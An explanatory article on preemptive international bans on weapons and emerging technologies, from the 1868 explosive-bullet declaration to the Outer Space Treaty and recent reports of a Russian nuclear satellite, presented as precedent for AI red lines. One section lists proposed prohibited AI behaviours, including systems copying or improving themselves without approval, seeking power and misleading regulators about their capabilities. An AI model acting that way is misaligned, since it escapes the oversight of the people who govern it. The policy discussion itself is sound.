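# Preemptive international bans on emerging technologies as precedents for AI red lines

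## What is a preemptive ban?

A preemptive ban is an international prohibition on a technology, or on one use of it, that states agree to before the technology is widely used. The technology may already have been prototyped or tested. The oldest example usually cited is from 1868, when a group of mostly European governments agreed not to use explosive bullets. In the twentieth century, states banned military activity in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, environmental warfare, and lasers designed to blind.

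Outside the military field, governments and scientists have tried to set similar limits on human cloning, heritable genome editing, geoengineering and gene drives, mostly through weaker instruments than treaties. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Gene drives are genetic constructs that pass to more than the usual half of offspring and so spread through a wild population. Researchers and campaigners who want international limits on artificial intelligence now cite several of these cases as precedents.

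### How early is "before deployment"?

In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, distinguished three stages at which law can regulate a weapon. Regulation can come before anyone has used the weapon in battle (*ex ante*), while the weapon is new and in limited use (*in media res*), or after long and wide use (*post facto*). The term "preemptive ban" covers bans at either of the first two stages.

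Sometimes the technology exists only as an idea. No state is known to have installed nuclear weapons on the ocean floor when the Seabed Treaty banned this in 1971. Nuclear weapons in space were further along by the time of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. No state had stationed a warhead in orbit, but the United States had set off nuclear explosions at very high altitude, including the Starfish Prime test of 1962. Blinding lasers were already on the market in early 1995, months before states banned them, when sellers were advertising two types that soldiers could have used against people. Environmental warfare had already been used by one state in one war. American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia between 1967 and 1972 to wash out supply routes, and a convention against such methods opened for signature in 1977.

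Claims that a ban was "the first" or that a weapon "never existed" therefore need some care. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to diplomats, describes blinding lasers as never produced, which is hard to reconcile with the advertisements. It also records China's praise for the laser ban as the first time in history that a weapon was "declared illegal and prohibited before it had actually been used". The 1971 Seabed Treaty is arguably an earlier preemptive ban, but of a different kind. The nuclear powers already owned thousands of warheads and gave up only one place to put them, whereas the laser ban covers a type of weapon wherever it is.

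Bans also differ in which acts they cover. A ban may cover research, testing, production, possession, transfer or use, but few cover all of these. The 1995 laser ban covers only use and transfer, so a state can design and store such a laser without breaking the ban. Bans also vary in duration. A moratorium is an agreed or declared pause that those who made it can lift. Some have an end date from the start, such as the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons agreed in 1899.

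### The legal forms

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the criteria: the agreement must be in writing, international law must govern it, the parties must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, and they must intend to create legal rights and duties. An agreement that meets these criteria is a treaty even if its title is "convention", "agreement" or "charter".

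A protocol is usually a treaty attached to an earlier treaty. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for example, sets general rules, and its separate protocols cover particular weapons. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. By July 2024, 127 states had joined the convention, and 110 of them had also joined its protocol on blinding lasers. This structure makes it easier to add a weapon later, because negotiators do not have to start from scratch, but it also means that members are not all bound by the same rules.

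Declarations cause the most confusion, because whether one is binding depends on what the governments intended. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves. The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, a General Assembly resolution, is one example. But the 1868 declaration on explosive bullets and the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong both bind their parties.

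Many large treaties also have a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where member states review how the treaty is working. Its decisions guide the members, but most are not legally binding unless the treaty gives the conference the power to bind them. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity used such decisions to address geoengineering in 2010 and gene drives in 2018.

A scientists' moratorium is a voluntary pause in research that involves no governments. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines. Such a moratorium has no legal force, so it depends on pressure from funders, employers, journals and other scientists. It is not strictly a preemptive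 ban, because states have agreed to nothing, but it can help bring about later laws.

A few terms recur in the history of all these instruments:

- **Signature** usually shows that a government means to join a treaty, and until it decides, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
- **Ratification** is the later step, often after a vote in parliament, by which a state that has signed accepts the treaty as binding. A state that never signed can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect, as the IAEA's *glossary of select depositary terms* (from the International Atomic Energy Agency) notes.
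- **Consensus** means that a conference adopts a text only if no participant objects, so that any one state can block it; the general law of treaties otherwise allows a conference to adopt a text by two thirds of the states voting.
- **Customary law** consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required, and it can bind states that never joined the treaty in question.

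### The main cases

In the table below, "verification" means procedures parties use to check each other's compliance, such as inspection, declaration or remote observation. "In force" means that an instrument binds its parties, whether or not they all obey it.

| Case and year | What is forbidden | Legal form | Verification | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Explosive projectiles under 400 grammes in war between the parties | Binding declaration | None | In force; the rule has passed into customary law |
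| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Dropping projectiles or explosives from the air, for five years | Binding declaration | None | Expired; most major powers did not join the 1907 renewal |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions | Treaty | On-site inspection by parties | In force |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Placing nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Treaty | None in orbit; visits to stations on the Moon | In force; US accusations against Russia since 2024 |
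| Seabed, 1971 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed outside a coastal zone | Treaty | Observation, consultation, inspection by agreement | In force |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Treaty | Complaints procedure, no routine inspection | In force, little used |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | Protocol to the CCW | None | In force |
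| Heritable genome editing, from 1997 | Changes to the genome that descendants would inherit | European regional treaty, national laws, scientists' calls for a moratorium | No international system | No global treaty; edited babies born in China in 2018 |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which states are asked to prohibit | Non-binding UN declaration | None | No binding UN treaty |
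| Geoengineering, 2010 | Projects that may harm biodiversity, until conditions are met; small studies exempt | Non-binding conference decision | None | Decision stands |
| Gene drives, 2018 | No outright ban; conditions for release into the wild | Non-binding conference decision | None | Decision stands |

All the binding worldwide agreements concern war or weapons, while the biological and climate cases rest on weaker texts. Where parties have a right to inspect, it covers a particular kind of place, namely a base in Antarctica, an installation on the seabed or a station on the Moon. None of these agreements lets one state search another's laboratories for a banned laser.

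### AI red lines and their precedents

An AI red line is an AI behaviour or use that an international agreement would forbid outright. The best-known campaign for such an agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Some of its example red lines would restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and others would restrict what AI systems themselves may do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already produced a list of the second kind, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It would rule out systems that copy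 or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help in designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to do any of these things.

There is no settled list of AI red lines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares two attempts to draw one up. Participants across the Global Call's workshops agreed on six domains: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. Participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and law, covered the same domains and added AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. Only some of these prohibitions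 would be preemptive. A ban on systems far more capable than people at every mental task could still come before anyone had built one, but the technology behind chatbots that pass themselves off as human would already have spread by the time a rule against them arrived.

Advocates cite the older bans chiefly to answer the objection that rival governments will never agree. The campaign's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning. The campaign's website adds the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting substances, among others. Most of these agreements cover things that armies or industries already had. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of an intolerable risk to the prohibitions on chemical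 weapons, biological weapons and landmines, all of which had been used in war. The declaration on human cloning is the clearest preemptive case on the campaign's list, but it is also one of the weakest in law because it is not binding. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

A draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is a closer match. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop its development until it can proceed safely. They model the opening article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but note that this treaty limits a threat that already exists, so they use the blinding laser protocol as their precedent for banning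 something that does not yet exist. Human Rights Watch had used the same protocol ten years earlier as its model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Scher and colleagues also note that the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. Their draft has to prevent even one accidental creation of superintelligence, so it also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it.

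### Agreement, obedience and effect

People who call a ban a success may mean that states agreed to it, that they obeyed it, or that they acted differently because of it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A ban's text, date and list of ratifying states are on record, but whether states comply is harder to establish. The Global Call mentions that states concluded the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War, which shows that hostile governments can sign the same prohibition. However, the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme after joining. Checking compliance requires access, and for most of the cases in the table nobody has a right to inspect. The absence of known violations is therefore stronger evidence of compliance for a military base in Antarctica, which inspectors can visit, than for a laser in a closed laboratory.

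A ban's effect is the hardest to establish, because doing so requires a comparison with a world without the ban. Governments accepted the 1899 balloon ban when aircraft had little offensive value, and several lost interest in renewing it once their own aviation had advanced, so they may have given up nothing they wanted. Blinding lasers raise the same doubt, since many armies saw limited use for them on the battlefield. Even Human Rights Watch writes only that the stigma of the ban "may have contributed" to their absence from war. No binding UN treaty prohibits human cloning, yet there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned child, so the restraint must come at least partly from national laws, the medical dangers or a lack of demand.

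Scher and colleagues cite earlier agreements to show that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Citing the laser protocol can thus support the claim that states are able to prohibit a weapon early, but it leaves open how much the prohibition achieved.

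## What became of the first bans on new weapons, from 1868 to 1907?

Between 1868 and 1907 governments agreed to ban bullets that explode, bullets that expand in the body, shells that spread poison gas, and bombs dropped from the air. The two bans on bullets have largely held. The gas ban collapsed in the First World War. The bombing ban expired in 1905, and most major military powers refused to renew it.

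### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 Russian military authorities developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit something hard. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded when it hit something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let any other country benefit from it, so it proposed an international ban, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a note in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

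Russia's motives were probably mixed. The Earl of Malmesbury told the House of Lords in July 1868 that the proposal did "the greatest possible honour to the Emperor of Russia", according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. Russia also remembered its enormous losses in the Crimean War of the 1850s, and it may have wanted to stop rival armies from adopting the bullet in large numbers.

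The proposal raised a problem of definition, because artillery shells explode too. An 1868 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive warned that Austria's gunners would have to give up their bombs, grenades and shrapnel. The negotiators avoided this with a weight limit. In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grammes, which covered rifle bullets but not artillery shells.

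Seventeen governments signed the ban on explosive bullets in 1868, and Baden and Brazil joined the following year. Only Persia and Brazil lay wholly outside Europe. The ban applied only to wars among these states, and it lapsed even then if an outside state joined the fighting. Britain, which counted on better weapons to make up for its small army, had pressed to limit the ban to its parties. That limit left British troops free to fire explosive bullets in colonial wars.

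Two other parts of the text mattered more in the long run. One was a promise to meet again when "future improvements" in weapons made a new agreement necessary. The other was the preamble's reasoning that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough to do this, and that weapons which needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces the modern rule against unnecessary suffering to this passage. The rule now binds all states as customary law, but governments have never settled how much suffering is unnecessary. At a meeting of experts in the 1970s, some objected that all suffering in war is unnecessary.

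### Expanding bullets, 1899

In the 1890s the British army complained that the small, fully jacketed bullet of its new rifles often passed through a man without stopping him. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a bullet whose jacket left the tip of the core exposed, so that the bullet spread on impact. This design was less novel than the explosive bullet. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, points out that most bullets before the mid-nineteenth century were soft lead and deformed in the same way.

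Critics in Parliament argued in 1898 that the "dum-dum" bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration. The government correctly answered that the bullet expanded and did not explode, but had more trouble answering the charge that it had ignored the spirit of the agreement.

The 26 states at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which Tsar Nicholas II had called, considered a ban on expanding bullets. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (1908) is the fullest early account in English. A Swiss delegate raised the subject, and Russia supplied a text banning bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, replied that in a frontier war in India, a man hit five times by the jacketed bullet had still walked a considerable distance to a British hospital to have his wounds dressed. He also argued that a wounded European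 soldier retires to an ambulance, whereas a "savage" keeps coming and "cuts off your head". A Russian delegate answered that both were men and deserved the same treatment.

The British side had a better argument, which an American officer, Captain Crozier, took up. The Russian text defined the banned bullets by their construction, and Crozier warned that armies might respond with a crueller design that the text did not mention. He proposed banning any bullet that inflicts uselessly cruel wounds. Other delegates found that too vague to enforce. The conference adopted the Russian version by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

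Humanitarian concern was again only one of the motives. Several delegations liked the ban because it would restrict Britain most, and British commentators said so at the time. British diplomatic papers suggest that the talk of colonial warfare partly hid a wish to keep such bullets available for wars in Europe. By 1907 the British government had decided that holding out was not worth the damage to its reputation, and Britain and Portugal both accepted the ban at the second Hague conference. The American delegation tried to reopen the question, but the chairman ruled that it was closed, which left the United States alone in its objection.

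### Gas shells

The 1899 conference also banned gas projectiles before anyone had made one that worked. Parties to the *Declaration IV2 concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote against the ban in the subcommittee.

Mahan gave three reasons, which Hull reprints. No army had a practical gas shell, so delegates could not know whether it would injure men more than war required. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them. Mahan also thought it made little sense to worry about choking men with gas when it was lawful to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred of them. Andrew White, who headed Mahan's delegation, was not persuaded. He noted in his diary that navies used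 torpedoes only against military forces, whereas gas bombs might kill women and children in towns, but as a layman he did not feel able to overrule the experts. Britain withheld its signature because the vote was not unanimous, then joined in 1907.

Any preemptive ban faces the first of Mahan's objections, because the weapon has no victims yet. Gas had victims within sixteen years, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915. The declaration's wording did not cover this method because it involved no projectile.

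### Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907

Russia also proposed the ban on dropping explosives from the air, and the delegates in 1899 at first voted almost unanimously to make it permanent. A week later Captain Crozier asked them to reconsider. He said it was right to forbid the use of balloons for now, because they could not be steered and would scatter small amounts of explosive on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that a steerable airship might one day strike a decisive point in a battle and shorten the war, and that nobody could yet say whether this would make war more or less humane. Russia sought a ten-year ban, but the conference settled on five years.

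The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the official record of who joined, shows that the ban was in force from September 1900 to September 1905. Germany, France, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan all ratified it. The United States, whose delegate had shaped the text, signed but did not ratify, and Britain did not join. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, a senior British general, was urging the armed forces to explore bombing from balloons.

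By the second conference in 1907, the positions had almost reversed. A steerable German balloon had just made a successful ascent. The French prime minister had spent two hours circling Paris in the airship *La Patrie*, and France was planning an airship corps for the forts on its German frontier. Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and Britain, now afraid that air power would undercut its navy, wanted one lasting until the end of a third peace conference. The British version passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. France and Germany voted against it, as did Russia, which had proposed the original ban. Japan abstained. Its delegates said they saw little use in binding themselves towards some powers while they had to keep perfecting air weapons against the others.

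The same reasoning influenced ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows that seventeen states were bound when war broke out in 1914. Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them. Like the other bans, this one applied only in wars among its parties, so it did not cover a war between Britain and Germany. It also did not cover the first successful bombing from an aeroplane, in November 1911, when Italy was fighting the Ottoman Empire in Libya. Italy had not signed the declaration, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but never ratified it.

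The 1907 ban on dropping explosives from balloons was to last until the end of the third peace conference, which never met, so the ban is still formally in force (lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*).

A 1907 change to the Hague rules on land warfare had wider reach. The rules already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and delegates who had wanted a permanent ban on bombing from the air got the words "by whatever means" added to cover aircraft. France had argued that these general rules made a special rule for aircraft unnecessary. The word "undefended" weakened the prohibition, because an attacker could say that any large city with troops or guns in it was defended.

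### Did the failed bans help later ones?

Some scholars of the laws of war defend early bans even where they failed. They argue that negotiators usually reuse older texts, draw analogies with weapons that are already illegal, and find it easier to tighten a rule than to invent one. They would therefore judge an early ban both by whether it restrained the weapon and by whether later negotiators could build on it. Their examples include the ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners won support for by comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

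The 1868 St Petersburg agreement on exploding bullets influenced later weapons rules. All three Hague declarations of 1899 refer to it in their preambles. Ardagh voted against the ban on expanding bullets but promised that Britain would respect the 1868 agreement in spirit as well as in letter, which made the British position hard to maintain. The agreement still affects armies today. The United States military, for example, conducts a legal review of every new bullet, partly to check whether it causes needless injury.

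By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1922 the governments at the Washington naval conference asked a commission of jurists to update the law, and in 1923 the commission produced the Hague Rules of Air Warfare. Article 22 would have outlawed bombing meant to terrorise civilians, destroy non-military private property, or injure non-combatants, but no government adopted the rules.

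Later efforts to limit air power were hampered because it was hard to define. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes League of Nations talks in 1926 and 1927 at which delegates could not agree whether to count engine horsepower, lifting capacity or personnel. Each delegation favoured the measure that suited its own air force. Delegates also worried that a country with a large civil air fleet could turn it to military use. The same worry helped to defeat an American proposal, made at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, to abolish all bombers. In the Second World War, air forces destroyed whole cities, and Allied bombing alone killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and Japan.

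Defenders of the early law can point to some signs of its later influence. France justified its 1915 bombing of German factories by saying that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s, and governments pledged at the start of the Second World War to spare civilians. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the rules as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 states finally adopted detailed treaty rules on air attacks against land targets, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

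These traces show that governments felt they had to justify themselves, but not that the law saved many lives. The 1977 protocol came seventy-eight years after the first balloon ban, and the destruction of cities during those years would probably have created demand for new rules even if nobody had met at The Hague in 1899. The claim that failed laws help produce later ones is also hard to disprove, because lawyers drafting a new treaty nearly always cite an old one.

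Gas fits the argument better. After the 1899 ban failed, states prohibited the use of gas again in 1925. The Hoover Institution notes that a convention agreed in 1993 also bans production and possession, and gives an international organisation strong powers to verify compliance. Ford, a former senior American arms control official, doubts that the Hague rules did much to soften the First World War, but finds it notable that armies did not use gas in the Second. Japan's use of it in China is an exception. But memories of the trenches and fear of retaliation in kind may explain this restraint just as well as the 1899 declaration does.

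Early law survived mostly as general principles. The rule against unnecessary suffering came to cover more than exploding bullets. The rule protecting towns from attack "by whatever means" outlasted the balloon, while the ban on attacks from balloons lost its practical effect.

Neil Renic, who also favours early regulation, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that it has the best chance when governments expect a battle-ready version of a weapon very soon. The laser ban fits this argument, but in 1907, when a usable bombing aircraft was only a few years away, the states that were furthest ahead, France and Germany, voted against renewing the balloon ban.

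## Why were nuclear weapons kept out of orbit, and is the ban holding?

Unlike France and Germany in 1907, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a weapon that they were closer to having than anyone else. Both could have put a nuclear bomb in orbit in the 1960s, but they promised not to, first in a 1963 UN resolution and then in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. They lost little by agreeing, because missiles on land and in submarines did the same job better.

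No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In November 2026, however, German media reported that Western intelligence services thought Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year. Russia denies this, and no launch had been reported by 5 December.

### What would a bomb in orbit have offered?

In August 1961, after the Soviet Union had sent two men into orbit, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that the same rockets could carry other loads to any place on Earth. The threat was plausible. A bomb already orbiting overhead could in principle reach a city in much less than the half-hour an intercontinental missile takes. It could also approach from the south, while American warning radars faced north, and it would survive an attack on Soviet missile bases.

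Military planners saw several drawbacks to putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and the most basic was timing. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. In that time the Earth's rotation moves the ground at the equator about 2,500 kilometres, so each circuit crosses different ground. A missile in a silo is always in range, but a single orbiting bomb would pass near a given city only a few times a day. An attacker who wanted to strike at a chosen moment would therefore need many bombs in orbit for each one in position.

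A bomb in orbit would also have been less accurate than a land-based missile. To bring the bomb down, a small rocket has to slow it at exactly the right point. The bomb moves at nearly eight kilometres a second, so firing the rocket one second late shifts the point of impact by nearly eight kilometres. American land-based missiles of the early 1960s typically landed within two or three kilometres of their targets.

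Orbiting bombs would also have been harder to control and maintain than missiles on the ground. An orbiting bomb would depend on a radio link that an enemy might jam, whereas officers could reach a missile crew by buried cable. Unlike a missile, it could not be repaired, and a fault might bring it down on the wrong country. It would also cost more, because every bomb would need a launch into orbit, a braking rocket, a heat shield and eventually a replacement, while a missile stays on the ground unless there is a war.

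Even the advantage of surprise was doubtful. A large attack would need many bombs in orbit, and launching them would alert the other side well in advance. Submarine-launched missiles offered a short flight time without this problem. The US Navy had Polaris missiles at sea from November 1960, and a submarine was much harder to find than a satellite on a predictable path.

### From Starfish Prime to resolution 1884

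On 9 July 1962 the United States launched a missile from Johnston Island in the Pacific and detonated its 1.4-megaton warhead in space, at a height of about 400 kilometres. The test, Starfish Prime, lit up the sky over Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and put out street lights in Honolulu.

The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a radiation belt, which damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites passing through it. The radiation damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). The damaged satellites included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

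Starfish Prime showed that a nuclear explosion in space harms the satellites of bystanders as well as those of the state responsible. It did not test an orbiting bomb, since the warhead exploded within 15 minutes of launch. The Soviet Union also tested nuclear weapons in space in this period. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water but does not cover unexploded bombs in orbit.

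In May 1962 President Kennedy asked a committee of officials to review policy on the military uses of space. Their main concern was to protect spy satellites, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960 and which Soviet diplomats wanted to outlaw. A ban limited to weapons of mass destruction suited the United States well, because it would rule out bombs that the armed forces did not need and still allow spy satellites. In September 1962 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that doing so would not be a rational strategy for either side in the foreseeable future.

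The difficulty was inspection, which the United States usually insisted on in arms control and the Soviet Union usually refused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, were uneasy about a ban without on-site inspection. The administration eventually accepted one because it judged that its tracking network would detect a significant deployment and that a few hidden bombs would not change the military balance.

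The Soviet Union also changed its position after the test ban, when it stopped tying any agreement on space to the removal of American bases abroad. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready for a separate agreement on nuclear weapons in orbit, and Kennedy responded favourably the next day.

On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. It welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states to refrain from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them in outer space in any other way. The resolution was not binding, which helped Kennedy because he did not need the Senate's consent for it.

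Turning the resolution into a treaty took just over three years. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft in June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. The US Senate approved it with no votes against, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told senators that the chiefs were still worried about verification in orbit.

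### What does Article IV forbid?

Article IV contains the treaty's arms control rules. Its first paragraph repeats the three prohibitions of resolution 1884 almost word for word and makes them binding. Its second paragraph adds stricter rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which the parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

| Place | Forbidden | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit around the Earth | Placing any object that carries nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Conventional weapons, anti-satellite weapons, spy satellites and other military satellites |
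| The Moon and other celestial bodies | Installing weapons of mass destruction; military bases, installations and fortifications; tests of any type of weapon; military manoeuvres | Military personnel doing research or other peaceful work; any equipment needed for peaceful exploration |
| Elsewhere in outer space | Stationing weapons of mass destruction in any manner | Missiles that cross space on the way to a target |
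| On the ground | Nothing | Designing, building and storing a nuclear-armed satellite |

The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats usually rely on a 1948 UN definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons with comparable effects. The treaty also does not define placing an object in orbit, which soon caused difficulty.

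The requirement of peaceful use applies to the Moon but not to the empty space around the Earth, and states have tested and deployed weapons there. In 1975 the Soviet Union fired a cannon from Salyut 3, a military space station. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, revealed that the service had deployed weapons in orbit, without saying what type (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). About a month later, China carried out a weapons test in space (Lawrence, 2026, *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*). Article IV does not prohibit such systems unless they carry weapons of mass destruction.

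### The fractional orbital bombardment system

On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing a new nuclear delivery system, which Americans called the fractional orbital bombardment system. A large missile put a payload into a very low orbit, and a braking rocket brought it down before it completed one circuit. The system could attack the United States over the South Pole, avoiding the northern radars, and its target was hard to predict until the braking rocket fired.

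McNamara said that this did not violate the treaty because the payload did not complete an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid states to develop such a system or test it without a nuclear warhead. But an object that has reached orbital speed and height will keep circling unless something slows it, so it is arguably in orbit from that moment. On this view, the tests were lawful only because they carried no nuclear warhead, and firing the weapon in war would have breached the treaty.

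The American government had reasons to prefer the lenient reading. A formal accusation could have wrecked the treaty in its first month, and McNamara did not consider the weapon very dangerous. The United States had considered and rejected a similar system. The Soviet version was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead. McNamara thought its most likely use was a surprise attack on bomber bases, which did not require much precision.

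The Soviet Union deployed 18 fractional orbital missiles from the late 1960s. Their main advantage began to disappear in the early 1970s, when American satellites became able to detect the heat of a missile launch whatever direction the missile took. The SALT II agreement, which the two powers signed in 1979, would have banned these missiles by name. It never entered into force, but the Soviet Union retired the system in 1983. The START I treaty of 1991 also banned such systems, and it did enter into force, but it expired in 2009. No treaty now prohibits them by name.

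The Soviet government authorised the missile in 1962, before either the resolution or the treaty existed, so there is little reason to think Soviet engineers stopped short of a full orbit to stay within the law. A partial orbit was enough to avoid the radars, and a bomb left in orbit would have had all the drawbacks described above.

China revived the idea in July 2021. A Chinese rocket sent a hypersonic glide vehicle, a manoeuvrable craft that flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, most of the way around the world before it came down in China. The Pentagon later said the vehicle flew about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. The Chinese foreign ministry said the flight was a test of a reusable spacecraft. There is no evidence that the vehicle carried a nuclear warhead, so the test did not breach Article IV on either reading. The test showed that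 a state trying to get past modern missile defences may find a fractional orbit useful again, since American interceptors mostly guard against missiles coming over the North Pole.

### The accusations against Russia

The current dispute became public in February 2024, when Mike Turner, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, pressed the Biden administration to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". The White House then confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear-capable (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The administration said Russia had not deployed it. President Putin replied that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space.

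The United States links the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 to the suspected weapon programme, which the Kremlin denies. Russia launched the satellite in February 2022, shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian officials said it was testing equipment under exposure to radiation and heavy charged particles, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). American officials doubted this. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart of the State Department said that no other spacecraft used that orbit, and that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia had described. The satellite may have failed in late 2024.

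In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV. Thirteen members voted for their draft resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space, but its own draft the following month failed to win enough votes. The veto broke no rule and left Russia's duties under the treaty unchanged. However, the American and Japanese draft also urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, which Article IV does not prohibit and which the United States suspected Russia of doing.

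The warnings became more specific in 2026. In June, the head of Germany's Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, said publicly that Russia was suspected of working on a way to put a nuclear explosive in orbit. In October, a report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the agency's view that Russia was developing a satellite for this purpose. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes the report as saying the weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites".

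On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the weapon, called Sputnik-S, had been standing fully built near Moscow for several years. Intelligence services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and the German Space Command thought a launch was possible before the end of December. Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational version of Cosmos 2553, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026).

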